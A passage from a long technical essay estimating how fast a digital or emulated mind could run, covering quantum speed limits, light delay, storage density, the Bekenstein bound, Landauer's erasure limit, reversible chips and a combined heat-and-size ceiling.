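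A limit on how fast a state can change doesn't show that a useful machine could run that fast. But Lloyd reports that individual gates in early quantum computers, which used atoms and light or the magnetism of atomic nuclei, did operate at the limit if E stands for the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. The gates were slow because that energy is tiny.

Noise makes the limit harder to reach. In *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, Sönnerborn (2026) works out exactly which systems reach it. A system in a perfectly known quantum state must combine the ground state with a single higher energy level, as the proof suggests. When noise leaves the state partly random, each possible state must be such a combination, with the same proportions, and must evolve within its own separate pair of energy states. A single quantum bit has only one pair, so any noise keeps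 it below the limit. Larger systems can tolerate some randomness, but only if enough of their states share the same two energies.

Sönnerborn also points out that the Margolus–Levitin theorem applies only to systems whose governing forces stay the same over time, and that no general version exists for systems whose forces vary. The forces vary in most computers, because a clock signal keeps changing the voltages on their gates. The theorem still applies if we treat the gate and the source of the signal as a single isolated system, but the limit then depends on the source's energy too and may be far too loose to be useful.

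*Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer must pass through its sequence of states in step with the operations it is meant to perform, which takes far more structure than the speed limits assume. The paper offers a proof that a computer able to run any program could still achieve the quantum rate. The proof applies to idealised designs and is little guide to what could be built from molecules.

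### Whether a computer could beat it

In 1962, before Margolus and Levitin proved their theorem, the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued that the energy in a piece of matter limits how many bits it can process per second. Bremermann's limit is usually given as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram, which is a quarter of the rate that Margolus and Levitin's formula gives for the same energy. His argument was weak, however. Lloyd lists three criticisms: Bremermann misinterpreted the uncertainty relation for energy and time, he overlooked the fact that many different states can have the same energy, and he left out nonlinear effects in communication. As an example of the second problem, a signal that can take a million distinguishable forms, all with the same energy, can carry about twenty bits with no more energy than one bit would need. Margolus and Levitin avoided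 this problem by counting changes of state instead of bits.

Their proof is sound, but using it as a limit on computing also requires assuming that every operation moves the computer to a new orthogonal state. Under that assumption, a program with G operations would take at least G times the minimum switching time. The assumption seems safe because, in an ordinary computer, every operation that changes a bit produces an orthogonal state, and a typical operation in a quantum computer very nearly does. A system with a small energy spread also has poorly defined timing, so if operations followed one another too closely, it would seem impossible to say which came first.

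Jordan shows that the assumption can fail. His machine follows a design by the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a row of quantum bits records how many operations the program has done. Exactly one bit is a 1, and its position gives the count. The 1 moves along the row like a particle along a track. The machine's parts interact so that each step forward applies the next operation and each step back undoes the last one.

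A quantum particle can be spread over many places at once, in a state called a wavepacket. Jordan makes the wavepacket about as wide as the entire program is long. This would normally be cheating, because the front of the packet would start in places where part of the work was already done. He prevents it by adding G operations that do nothing before the program's G real ones, and G more after them. The whole packet starts over the first idle stretch, where the machine holds only its input, and ends over the last, where the machine holds only the finished output.

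As it moves, the packet goes through essentially three orthogonal states, one for each stretch of the track, no matter how many operations the program has. The packet overlaps almost entirely with where it was a moment earlier, so a single operation barely changes the overall state. The machine obeys the Margolus–Levitin theorem, but the theorem restricts only the few changes from one orthogonal state to another, and G operations take place between those changes. The operations still happen in order. The time of each one is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, because the 1 has to pass the fifth place before it reaches the sixth.

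Because the packet is wide, it has very little energy. In the basic version of the design, the energy falls as 1/G² as the program gets longer, while the number of operations per second falls only as 1/G. The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows without limit as G increases. Real packets spread as they travel, so Jordan's worked example adds 2G idle operations at each end to make room. The program then finishes correctly with a probability of at least 88%.

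This refutes the claim that energy alone limits the speed of computing, but it doesn't provide a faster computer. The basic machine slows down as its program grows, though it needs even less energy than its speed would suggest. A second version keeps a constant speed while its energy spread shrinks. Either machine could speed up without limit at constant energy only if the forces between its parts kept getting stronger as the program got longer. Jordan leaves open whether limiting the strength of those forces would restore a limit on speed, and whether such delicate machines could correct the errors that noise causes.

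Drexler's ceiling therefore still holds for the machines that Jordan describes. Their speed depends on how strongly neighbouring parts interact, and in molecular matter those interactions are a few electronvolts at most. At 1 eV, the 1 would move along its track on the order of 10^15 places per second, much the same as before. K = 10^12 / D is best regarded as an estimate based on the strength of matter. The quantum speed limits make this estimate plausible but do not prove it.

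Jordan himself thinks unlimited speed unlikely, and shows how two further assumptions would rule it out. Suppose that a cubic metre can hold at most ρ quantum bits and that signals travel no faster than v. Neighbouring bits are then about ρ^(−1/3) metres apart, so an operation on two neighbours takes at least

t = 1 / (ρ^(1/3) × v).

An operation on two bits chosen at random from a machine of n bits takes about n^(1/3) times as long as one on neighbouring bits, because they are usually farther apart. For practical machines, the size of atoms probably limits ρ, and the speed of light limits v. Jordan also considers gravitational limits on density, but warns against simply putting them into the formula, because at such extremes it may be unclear what it means for two bits to be neighbours.

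## How small a fast mind must be: light delay and packing density

Jordan's formula for the shortest possible operation depends on how fast signals travel and how densely a machine packs its bits. Engineers can increase signal speed very little, because signals in today's machines already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. According to Sandberg, electric cables carry them at 50 to 99% of light speed, optical fibres at about 70%, and radio links at nearly 100%. If a processor becomes a million times faster, a signal still takes about as long to cross the machine, and the processor could complete a million times as many steps in the meantime.

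### When a brain-sized machine is too big

Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and light is about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest of them. To run a brain K times faster in a machine of the same size, without lengthening the delays between its parts in subjective time, each signal has to travel K times as fast. The links that replace the fastest fibres reach the speed of light at K = 2.5 million. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, makes the same comparison for circuit boards, whose signals travel at about half the speed of light, and puts the maximum speed-up between one million and 300 million. The lower figure comes from the fastest fibres and the higher one from the slowest. A brain has both, so the lower figure applies unless the mind can tolerate longer subjective delays than a brain does.

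An older review by Sandberg, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), offers a way to compare delays in very different machines:

delay ratio = length / (signal speed × cycle time),

where a cycle is the time one part takes to change state. A brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a millisecond to fire. Its delay ratio is therefore about 1, which means that a signal crosses the brain in roughly one cycle. In a machine that uses light and runs a mind at speed K, a cycle is one subjective millisecond, or 0.001/K seconds. To keep the brain's ratio, the machine can be no longer than

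L = c × 0.001 s / K = 300 km / K,

where c is the speed of light. That is 300 metres at K = 1,000, 30 centimetres at K = 10^6 and 0.3 millimetres at K = 10^9.

Present-day supercomputers have delays well above this minimum. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to pass between two nodes of LineShine, and light travels 320 metres in that time. So most of the delay presumably comes from the network's electronics, and engineers can still reduce it.

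A mind running at K = 10^9 would have to be smaller than a desktop computer. At that speed, light covers 30 centimetres per subjective second, so a signal would take more than a subjective second to cross a box 40 centimetres long, which is longer than a person needs to hear a question and begin to answer. An online essay from about 2011, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, suggests that a box the size of a desktop computer would be small enough. It also gives the distance light covers per subjective second as 300 centimetres, apparently a slip.

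### How many atoms a mind needs

A machine that shrinks still has to hold the mind's memory. Sandberg's 2019 paper takes one bit per atom as the likely limit for molecular hardware. Diamond has 1.8 × 10^29 atoms per cubic metre, so the reference mind's 10^15 bits would fill a cube with sides of 18 micrometres, less than the width of a human hair. Light crosses that distance in 6 × 10^-14 seconds. If the crossing may take one subjective millisecond, then

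K ≤ 0.001 / (6 × 10^-14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^10.

A sphere of the same volume is 22 micrometres across. The maximum speed-up is 1.4 × 10^10 if signals have to go from one side to the other, and 2.7 × 10^10 if they only have to go from the centre to the surface, so the limit is about 2 × 10^10.

For a cube, the general formula is

K ≤ c × τ × (ρ / M)^(1/3),

where τ is the subjective time a crossing may take, ρ is the number of bits per cubic metre and M is the number of bits in the memory. (Sandberg's 2019 paper has a version for a sphere, but misprints it with a cube root in place of a cube.) The table applies the formula to three kinds of storage. The first two densities come from Sandberg's 1999 review.

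| Storage | Bits per cubic metre | Side of a cube holding 10^15 bits | Highest K, 1 ms crossing | Highest K, 10 ms crossing | Highest K, 100 ms crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive protein, theoretical best | 10^18 | 10 cm | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Drexler's molecular memory | 5 × 10^27 | 58 µm | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Diamond, one bit per atom | 1.8 × 10^29 | 18 µm | 1.7 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^12 |

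Drexler's memory design is a plastic in which each bit depends on whether a certain carbon atom carries hydrogen or fluorine. He estimated that it would take around ten atoms per bit, allowing room for the reading devices, compared with 32 for DNA.

Because of the cube root, errors in the density or the memory size have little effect on the ceiling. The highest estimate of a brain's memory is 200 times the lowest, but it reduces the diamond ceiling only from 6 × 10^10 to 1 × 10^10. Processors would also take up little room. At K = 2 × 10^10 and 10^15 steps per second, one subjective millisecond lasts about 50 steps, so the machine needs 2 × 10^10 processors to perform that millisecond's 10^12 operations. Each processor could contain 50,000 atoms before the processors together occupied as much space as the memory, and even that doubling of the volume would lower K by only a fifth.

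The result is close to the limit set by the strength of chemical bonds, which was between 5 × 10^9 and 5 × 10^10 for the reference mind. The agreement is partly luck, since one figure depends on the mind's serial depth and the other on its memory. But it means that if engineers could escape one limit, they would gain little before reaching the other.

Light delay hardly affects neighbouring parts. Sandberg calculates that atoms in diamond could exchange signals in 1.2 × 10^-18 seconds, about a thousandth of the time the fastest molecular switch takes for one step. During that step light travels 300 nanometres, the length of a row of well over a thousand atoms. Small processors could therefore run at full speed, and only signals between distant regions would cause delays.

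### Minds with slow connections

The last two columns of the table assume that distant parts of a mind can lag behind one another by 10 or 100 subjective milliseconds. Brains tolerate such lags. A signal in the slowest fibres would take 200 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres, and Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds. From this he calculates that a human-like mind at K = 1 could extend over 30,000 kilometres before light delay slowed it down. The same lag would limit the mind to 30 metres at K = 10^6 and 3 centimetres at K = 10^9.

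He explains how people react quickly despite such slow coordination. Low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower systems step in when needed. The conscious mind then tends to credit itself with actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more such levels could be much larger and still feel like a single mind, because its slow upper levels would experience the work of the fast lower ones as their own. One reader of the 2011 essay was more doubtful, pointing out that some theories treat consciousness as essentially serial. On those theories, a mind might have hardware both on Earth and near Jupiter, but a single stream of consciousness could not span both places.

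For molecular hardware, this dispute affects size more than speed. If a mind could tolerate 100-millisecond crossings, light delay would allow K = 1.7 × 10^12, but its switches would still limit it to around 5 × 10^10. At K = 10^10, however, tolerating 100-millisecond crossings instead of one-millisecond ones would let the machine be 3 millimetres wide instead of 30 micrometres, with a million times the volume. The extra space would be useful for wiring and for removing heat, and heat probably limits such dense machines before light delay does.

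### The Bekenstein bound

One bit per atom is a guess about engineering. A more fundamental limit comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who proposed in 1981 that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For matter at rest, this is 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius.

*Energy Conditions and Quantum Information* (2025) presents the argument by imagining that an object falls into a black hole of radius R. The second law of thermodynamics says total entropy, a logarithmic count of the states a system could be in, cannot decrease. Since the object's entropy disappears behind the horizon, the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. The object's energy E increases the radius in proportion to E, and so increases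 the area in proportion to R × E. The object's entropy therefore can't exceed the resulting increase in the black hole's entropy. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) explains a related limit that doesn't involve energy, which is that no region can hold more entropy than a black hole with the same surface area. Otherwise, adding energy could turn the region into a black hole with more entropy than its area allows.

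Ordinary matter stores far less information than the Bekenstein bound allows. The diamond sphere that holds the reference mind's memory weighs 2 × 10^-11 kilograms and has a radius of 11 micrometres, so the bound would allow it 6 × 10^27 bits, six trillion times what it holds. The formula counts the energy of the object's mass, and nearly all of that energy is in atomic nuclei, which stay the same whatever the memory stores.

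Converting a computer's mass to light would let it store more, but still far less than the Bekenstein bound allows. A kilogram of diamond holds 5 × 10^25 bits at one bit per atom. Sandberg gives 2 × 10^31 bits for a kilogram of light confined to a litre, while the Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. He concludes that the formula for light, which counts the states that particles in a box can actually occupy, is in practice a much stronger limit than the Bekenstein bound. To store more bits per cubic metre than diamond could, a computer would need matter far denser than atoms, such as the material of dead stars.

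The bound also implies a minimum switching time, because a switch must be large enough to contain its bits and light takes time to cross it. Sandberg calculates this time for a switch that handles two bits. It is about a fourteenth of the minimum that Margolus and Levitin's theorem sets for a long sequence of steps at the same energy, so the bound doesn't restrict speed any further in this case.

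### What the bound measures

Physicists have had trouble saying exactly what the bound limits. In quantum field theory, even empty space has correlations across any boundary drawn through it, and these make the entropy of a region infinite. In 2008 Horacio Casini removed the infinity by subtracting the contribution of empty space. His version is based on relative entropy, which measures how well measurements made only inside a region can distinguish its state from the vacuum. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) gives an intuitive reading, in which excited states are hard to tell apart from the vacuum, and extra energy or extra space makes the difference easier to detect.

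Casini's version also deals with an old objection. If nature had an enormous number N of particle species with the same mass, a box containing one particle of unknown species would have an entropy of log N, and a large enough N would break the bound without any extra energy. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2024) reports that detailed calculations nevertheless agree with the bound. It also points out that Casini found a precise substitute for the product of radius and energy, but not for either one separately.

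In *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, Longo (2024) proved a bound closer in form to Bekenstein's original. If a state differs from the vacuum only inside a region of width 2R, its relative entropy is at most 2πR times its energy, in units where ħ and c equal 1. The proof uses only general principles of quantum field theory. Longo cautions that Bekenstein's own inequality still has no complete and rigorous derivation, and that its physical meaning is still under discussion. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) adopts the relative-entropy form as the rigorous one, because only relative entropy stays finite, and mentions weaker versions for states that don't quite fit inside the region.

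The bound matters for a memory only if it limits the information that someone can write and read back. Hayden and Wang tested this with a sender, Alice, who can act anywhere in space, and a receiver, Bob, who accelerates at a constant rate and so has access to only part of it. To Bob, empty space contains a faint glow of heat that obscures weak signals. Alice encodes her message in her choice of which particle species to excite. The bound limits how many ordinary bits or quantum bits Bob can recover, but not how many "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether a state matches a given one. Bob can receive more and more zero-bits as the number of species grows. But when Hayden and Wang limited both Alice and Bob in space and energy, zero-bits obeyed a version of the bound too. These limits also apply to a mind whose memory sits in one small machine, because it writes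 and reads in the same place. The bound is therefore a safe upper limit for its memory, though far too high to be useful for molecular hardware.

### How far apart fast minds can live

Light delay also affects conversation. If a reply has to arrive within 0.1 subjective seconds, the signal must go there and back in that time, so the partners can be at most

c × 0.1 s / (2K) = 15,000 km / K

apart. At K = 1,000 this is 15 kilometres, the distance that Hanson gives for emulated workers who want to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay. At K = 10^6 it is 15 metres.

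| Partner's location | Round trip in calendar time | Subjective wait at K = 1,000 | Subjective wait at K = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20,000 years | 20 million years |

The engineer Keith Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, concluded from delays like these that fast societies would be tiny, though his figure for the delay to the far side of the Earth's orbit, 2,169 years, is much too high. He allowed two subjective seconds for a round trip, as in a tolerable telephone call. At K = 10^6, that means nobody can live more than 300 metres from anyone else. Henson pictured a hollow sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean for cooling, with 28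 million minds housed in ten-centimetre cubes in a single layer over its surface. Each further tenfold speed-up divides the sphere's diameter by ten and its area by a hundred, so the population would fall to 280,000 at K = 10^7 and to 2,800 at K = 10^8.

The number of minds falls a hundredfold with each tenfold speed-up because Henson arranges them in a single layer, so that water can reach every one. If minds could fill the whole sphere, it would hold 14 billion at K = 10^6, and the number would fall a thousandfold with each tenfold speed-up. Henson also keeps the minds the same size at every speed. Above about K = 3 million, a ten-centimetre mind is too large to keep the brain's own delay ratio, so faster minds would have to shrink along with their community. The sphere would then always be a thousand minds wide, and its surface would hold about three million minds at any speed, if such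 small machines could be cooled.

In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson accepts most of the arithmetic but rejects two assumptions. Henson expected minds to run as fast as possible because quick thinking attracts mates. Hanson replies that emulated minds don't reproduce through sex and might not be able to afford such speeds. He also doubts that conversation without delay determines how large a society can be. People shared cultures when messages took weeks, many separate cultures persist although almost everyone can now talk instantly, and the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He expects some unit of organisation to extend about as far as people can talk easily, but he also expects important dealings over longer distances. By his standard of weeks, one culture could span the Earth up to about K = 10^7, where a reply from the other side takes 15 subjective days.

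Minds could also move closer together. Henson suggests leaving about a tenth of the hardware empty so that people can transfer their programs near to whomever they want to talk to. Transferring the reference mind over a link that carries 10^12 bits per second would take 17 minutes, and minds waiting for it at K = 10^6 would experience this as 32 years. More links in parallel would shorten the transfer but not the light delay.

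The 2011 essay predicts that fast groups would drift apart culturally. It compares the delay of a long-distance message with the millisecond in which a neuron fires. When messages took months, the ratio was above 10^9, and dialects grew into separate languages. Today it is around 100, and cultures seem to be converging. At K = 10^6, it would return to 10^8, roughly its level before the telegraph. Readers objected that a patient mind could wait for a reply, or pause itself until one came. In *Upload/Download*, a mailing-list exchange with Henson, Resch (2024) agrees with him about distance and expects large populations to live in compact clusters, with backup copies elsewhere.

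In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects minds to separate by speed as well as by distance. Speeds gather into classes about eight times apart, and cities may divide into regions for different speeds. Workers at K = 1,000 or slower can deal with people across a whole city without moving their hardware, but goods still travel slowly. At K = 1,000, an 18-minute lorry trip of 15 kilometres would seem to take twelve and a half days, so Hanson expects these workers to make things locally and avoid space travel.

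Sandberg thinks this would make an empire hard to control. An empire cannot survive if a rebellious province has time to build an army before troops arrive from the capital, and provinces have more reason to break away when local thinking speeds up but communication doesn't. At K = 10^6, word of a revolt on the other side of the Earth would reach the capital in 18 subjective hours, but troops flying at 1,000 kilometres per hour would take about 2,300 subjective years to arrive. A government at that speed could therefore keep order only with forces already in the province.

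## Heat, reversible computing and the ceiling for ordinary matter

Light delay forces a fast mind to be small, and a small machine has little surface for losing heat. A mind that runs ten times as fast performs ten times as many operations per second in a machine with a hundredth of the surface area. If each operation releases the same amount of heat, each square centimetre must carry away a thousand times as much heat per second. How far the mind can be sped up therefore depends on the minimum heat an operation can release.

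### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer has to release heat whenever it erases information. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever its value was before. A box that contains a single gas molecule makes the argument concrete. A partition divides the box, and the molecule stands for 0 if it is in the left half and for 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule must be on the left. One molecule in a volume v at absolute temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving the volume from V to V/2 therefore takes an amount of work equal to

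W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

The walls keep the molecule at the same temperature throughout, so all of this work passes into the surroundings as heat.

Erasing a bit of unknown value reduces its possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

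The limit applies only to information that the machine can't recover. In a 1999 review, Sandberg points out that a computer with two records it knows to be identical can use one to clear the other reversibly, with no minimum amount of heat released.

The philosopher John Norton attacked the derivation in *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005). He argued that a memory cell holding data is in one definite state, even if nobody knows which, so it is a mistake to give it the entropy of a molecule that moves through both halves of the box. He attributed the entropy in the example to removing the partition, which lets the molecule spread irreversibly into the whole volume, and said nobody had shown that every method of erasure must include such a step. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett had defended the principle in 2003. He granted that it is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it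 still had explanatory value. *Finite-time erasing of information stored in fermionic bits* (Diana, 2012) goes further and calls it an immediate consequence of the second law in stochastic thermodynamics, the modern theory of small, fluctuating systems. That won't persuade Norton, because the theory assigns entropy to uncertainty about a memory's state, which he rejects.

### What the experiments measured

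Several experiments have approached the limit in particular devices, though they can't show that every conceivable device obeys it. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a microscopic particle in one of two energy wells, then measured the heat released when they erased the bit by forcing the particle into a chosen well. Later tests used a similar particle in a feedback trap and magnetic flux in a superconducting circuit. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer, 2020) reports that such experiments have shown that the energy needed to erase a bit can fall to kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT, if the erasure is slow enough.

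*Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) reports a test of a quantum version of Landauer's principle on a single trapped ultracold ion. The principle held once its formula included quantum correlations between the ion and its surroundings. These correlations made erasure release more heat than in the classical case.

Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, studied a generalised form of the principle, which relates a system's change in entropy and the energy that passes into its environment to the correlations between the two. They used two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, each 49 micrometres long, and treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment. Atoms could at first tunnel between the clouds. The team raised a barrier between the clouds within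 about two milliseconds and followed the result for up to 65 milliseconds. For each measurement, they released the clouds and photographed the pattern they made as they fell and overlapped. The measurements agreed with the theory for systems of several sizes. But the energy term was small and the team did not erase a bit, so the experiment supports the theory behind the Landauer limit more than it tests how much energy it takes to run a memory.

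Among proposed computer components, a superconducting memory that stores each bit in a single vortex of current would come closest to the Landauer limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a simulation-based estimate that it would use about five times the limit at −269 °C, excluding the energy used by the refrigerator.

### The cost of erasing quickly

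Reaching the limit exactly would take forever. A particle that moves through a fluid meets friction, and if it has to cover the same distance in half the time, it moves twice as fast against twice the drag. The extra heat therefore doubles. Proesmans and colleagues worked out the least heat for a bit stored in this way. Let t be the time allowed for the erasure and t₀ roughly the time the particle would need to wander at random from one state to the other. The minimum lies between

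kT × (ln 2 + t₀/2t) and kT × (ln 2 + 2t₀/t).

The lower value applies to very fast erasures, and the higher one is an upper bound that some slow erasures reach. The best fast method pushes the particle just across the boundary between the wells, then lets it settle. The particle is pushed half as far in the same time, so it moves at half the speed and loses a quarter as much energy to friction. Even so, an erasure that takes a hundredth of t₀ releases at least 50 kT of extra heat, about seventy times the Landauer limit.

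The experiments exceeded this minimum. Bérut's released 5.7 times as much extra heat as necessary at its speed, and two later ones released 4.0 and 3.1 times as much as necessary at theirs. Working memory chips don't follow the formula. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which slower erasure released more heat, in proportion to the time taken, presumably because a powered cell leaks current for as long as it is on.

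There may also be a minimum time for erasing a bit. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of one electron-like particle and allowed to interact strongly with its surroundings. Their result suggests a minimum of ħ/kT, which is 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds at room temperature. If each of the 20 serial steps in a subjective millisecond had to wait for an erasure, K could not exceed 2 × 10^9.

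A computer can, however, move unwanted bits into spare cells and erase them slowly while it carries out the next steps. The time needed for erasure is therefore not itself a firm limit on thinking speed, though moving and storing the bits would take extra operations and memory.

### How much power a fast mind needs

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so eight bits disappear, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. The reference mind would then erase 10^16 bits per subjective second. At the Landauer limit and at room temperature, its power is

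10^16 × 2.9 × 10^-21 × K ≈ 2.9 × 10^-5 × K watts.

Forethought also estimates that chips in March 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. Better chips would reduce the last column in proportion.

| K | Power at the Landauer limit | Power on chips of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 W | 100 W |
| 1,000 | 0.03 W | 100 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 29 W | 100 MW |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29 kW | 100 GW |

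A subjective year takes the same energy at every speed, as long as faster operations don't release more heat. On the 2025 chips it takes about 880 kilowatt-hours, whether it runs in a calendar year or half a minute. At the Landauer limit it takes 900 joules, the food energy in a twentieth of a gram of sugar. High speed is difficult because so much heat appears in so small a space.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information. If each operation erased 500 bits, the mind would need fifty times as much power. To erase only ten, the circuit has to avoid erasing anything until it has an answer.

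### Computing without erasing

A gate loses information if its output doesn't always reveal its input. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always reveals its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if every output corresponds to exactly one input. An AND gate becomes reversible if it also outputs its two inputs and records the answer in a way that it can undo.

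Landauer thought this would be useless in practice because the computer's memory would fill with leftover bits. The reference mind would produce 10^16 of them per subjective second, enough to fill a memory of 10^15 bits in a tenth of a subjective second. Bennett solved this problem in 1973. As Works in Progress explains, his computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value without erasing it. The machine performs about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the leftover bits until then. Later versions of the method save memory by clearing these bits in stages.

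A mind running on a reversible computer would still have to erase some information. Correcting an error erases information because it turns several possible wrong states into one right one. Sandberg notes that errors can take little energy to handle, because stronger bonds make them exponentially rarer. Input from outside also fills memory, and the computer can't run the outside world backwards to get rid of it. Forgetting erases information too. In the simplest neuron models, a cell resets after it fires, so different earlier states lead to the same later one. A program could record which earlier state it came from, but only until its memory was full.

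Reversible steps release heat too, and they release more at higher speed. A conventional chip changes a 0 to a 1 by suddenly connecting a wire to the supply voltage. If the wire has capacitance C and the voltage is V, the rush of current wastes CV²/2 as heat, however good the conductor is. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually over a time t. With a resistance R in the path, the loss is about

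CV² × (RC/t),

so a change that takes twice as long wastes half as much. The chip can then recover most of the energy as it lowers the voltage again. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, the physicist Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire, put the consequence this way: halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. She means the energy used in a given time, since each step wastes half as much and there are half as many steps. Two such chips do the work of one fast chip on half the power.

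In theory, frictionless machines avoid this trade-off. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, which collide on a frictionless table and need no power once they are moving. Bennett calculated that the changing gravitational pull of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would throw the balls off course within a few hundred collisions. Correcting their paths would require erasing information about the errors, which generates heat.

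### Why reversible logic favours many minds

Reversible logic gives its greatest advantage in large machines, which have less surface for each unit of volume. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) analyses how much computing a region of space can sustain. A conventional computer releases a fixed minimum of heat per operation, and that heat has to leave through the region's outer surface. Its throughput can therefore grow only as fast as the surface area A, and in a large machine only an outer shell can do any work.

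In a reversible computer with volume V and surface area A, where each part takes r steps per second, the heat per step is proportional to r, so the total heat per second is proportional to V × r². The surface can remove heat only at a rate proportional to A, so r can be at most proportional to √(A/V), and the total throughput, V × r, at most proportional to √(A × V). Michael Frank had found this rule for one kind of reversible machine, and Earley argues that no other kind can beat it. A quantum computer that constantly checks itself for errors follows the same rule, but one that can't check often enough follows the rule for conventional machines.

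Making a reversible computer a hundred times as wide increases its throughput by a factor of 100,000, compared with 10,000 for a conventional computer, but each of its parts then runs at a tenth of the speed. The extra volume therefore allows many more minds, each of them slower. Earley's result suggests that a digital population could be larger, but it is little evidence for a high K.

### What the test chips have achieved

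Reversible chips are at an early stage. Frank worked on test systems at MIT in the 1990s that showed the logic worked, but the chips of that period relied on external power supplies, which, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025), lost the energy the chips had recovered. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, has a power supply on the chip. This supply contains a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, and recovers much of the energy it delivers to the logic.

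Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that, at a data rate of 500 megahertz, a conventional circuit would have used 1.77 times as much energy as the capacitor array on Vaire's chip and 1.41 times as much as its adder. The chip therefore saved 44% and 29%, less than the 50% that simulations had predicted. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* also reports a saving of around 30%. Vaire claimed in May 2025 that it could halve the energy needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

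Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic on this chip simple and concentrated on the resonator, and that it would aim for competitive performance with the second chip. The company plans a 4,000-fold improvement in efficiency, but probably not for another 10 or 15 years. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described the technology as a promising component that needed further demonstrations. So far the chips have shown that a circuit can recover some of its energy at a useful speed. They remain millions of times above the Landauer limit, and at 500 megahertz and D = 20 their clock would limit a mind to K = 25,000.

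### The ceiling from heat and size together

To combine heat with light delay, take a cube that light can cross in one subjective millisecond. Its sides are 300 km / K long. Suppose it runs at the Landauer limit with ten erasures per operation, and a coolant removes 1 kilowatt from each square centimetre of its surface. That cooling rate assumes good engineering and is about a sixth of what the Sun's surface emits per square centimetre.

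The mind produces 2.9 × 10^-5 × K watts. The cube's six faces have a total area of 5.4 × 10^11 / K² square metres, so the coolant can remove 5.4 × 10^18 / K² watts. The two are equal when

K³ = 5.4 × 10^18 / (2.9 × 10^-5) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23,

which gives K ≈ 6 × 10^7. Such a mind would be a cube five millimetres wide that gave off 1.6 kilowatts, about as much as a hair dryer, and it would live through nearly two subjective years per calendar second. This is several hundred times slower than the ceilings from light delay and chemical bonds. Because K depends on a cube root, it takes a very large change in the assumptions to move it far.

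| Assumptions | Highest K | Width of the cube | Heat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6 × 10^7 | 5 mm | 1.6 kW |
| Chips of 2025 | 4 × 10^5 | 80 cm | 38 MW |
| No coolant, only radiation at 1,000 K | 7 × 10^6 | 4 cm | 0.7 kW |
| Water pumped through the cube | 1.5 × 10^8 | 2 mm | 4 kW |
| Machine at 77 K, same heat removal | 9 × 10^7 | 3 mm | 0.7 kW |
| Reversible logic (D = 20, break-even step of 10^-13 s) | 1 × 10^8 | 3 mm | 0.6 kW |
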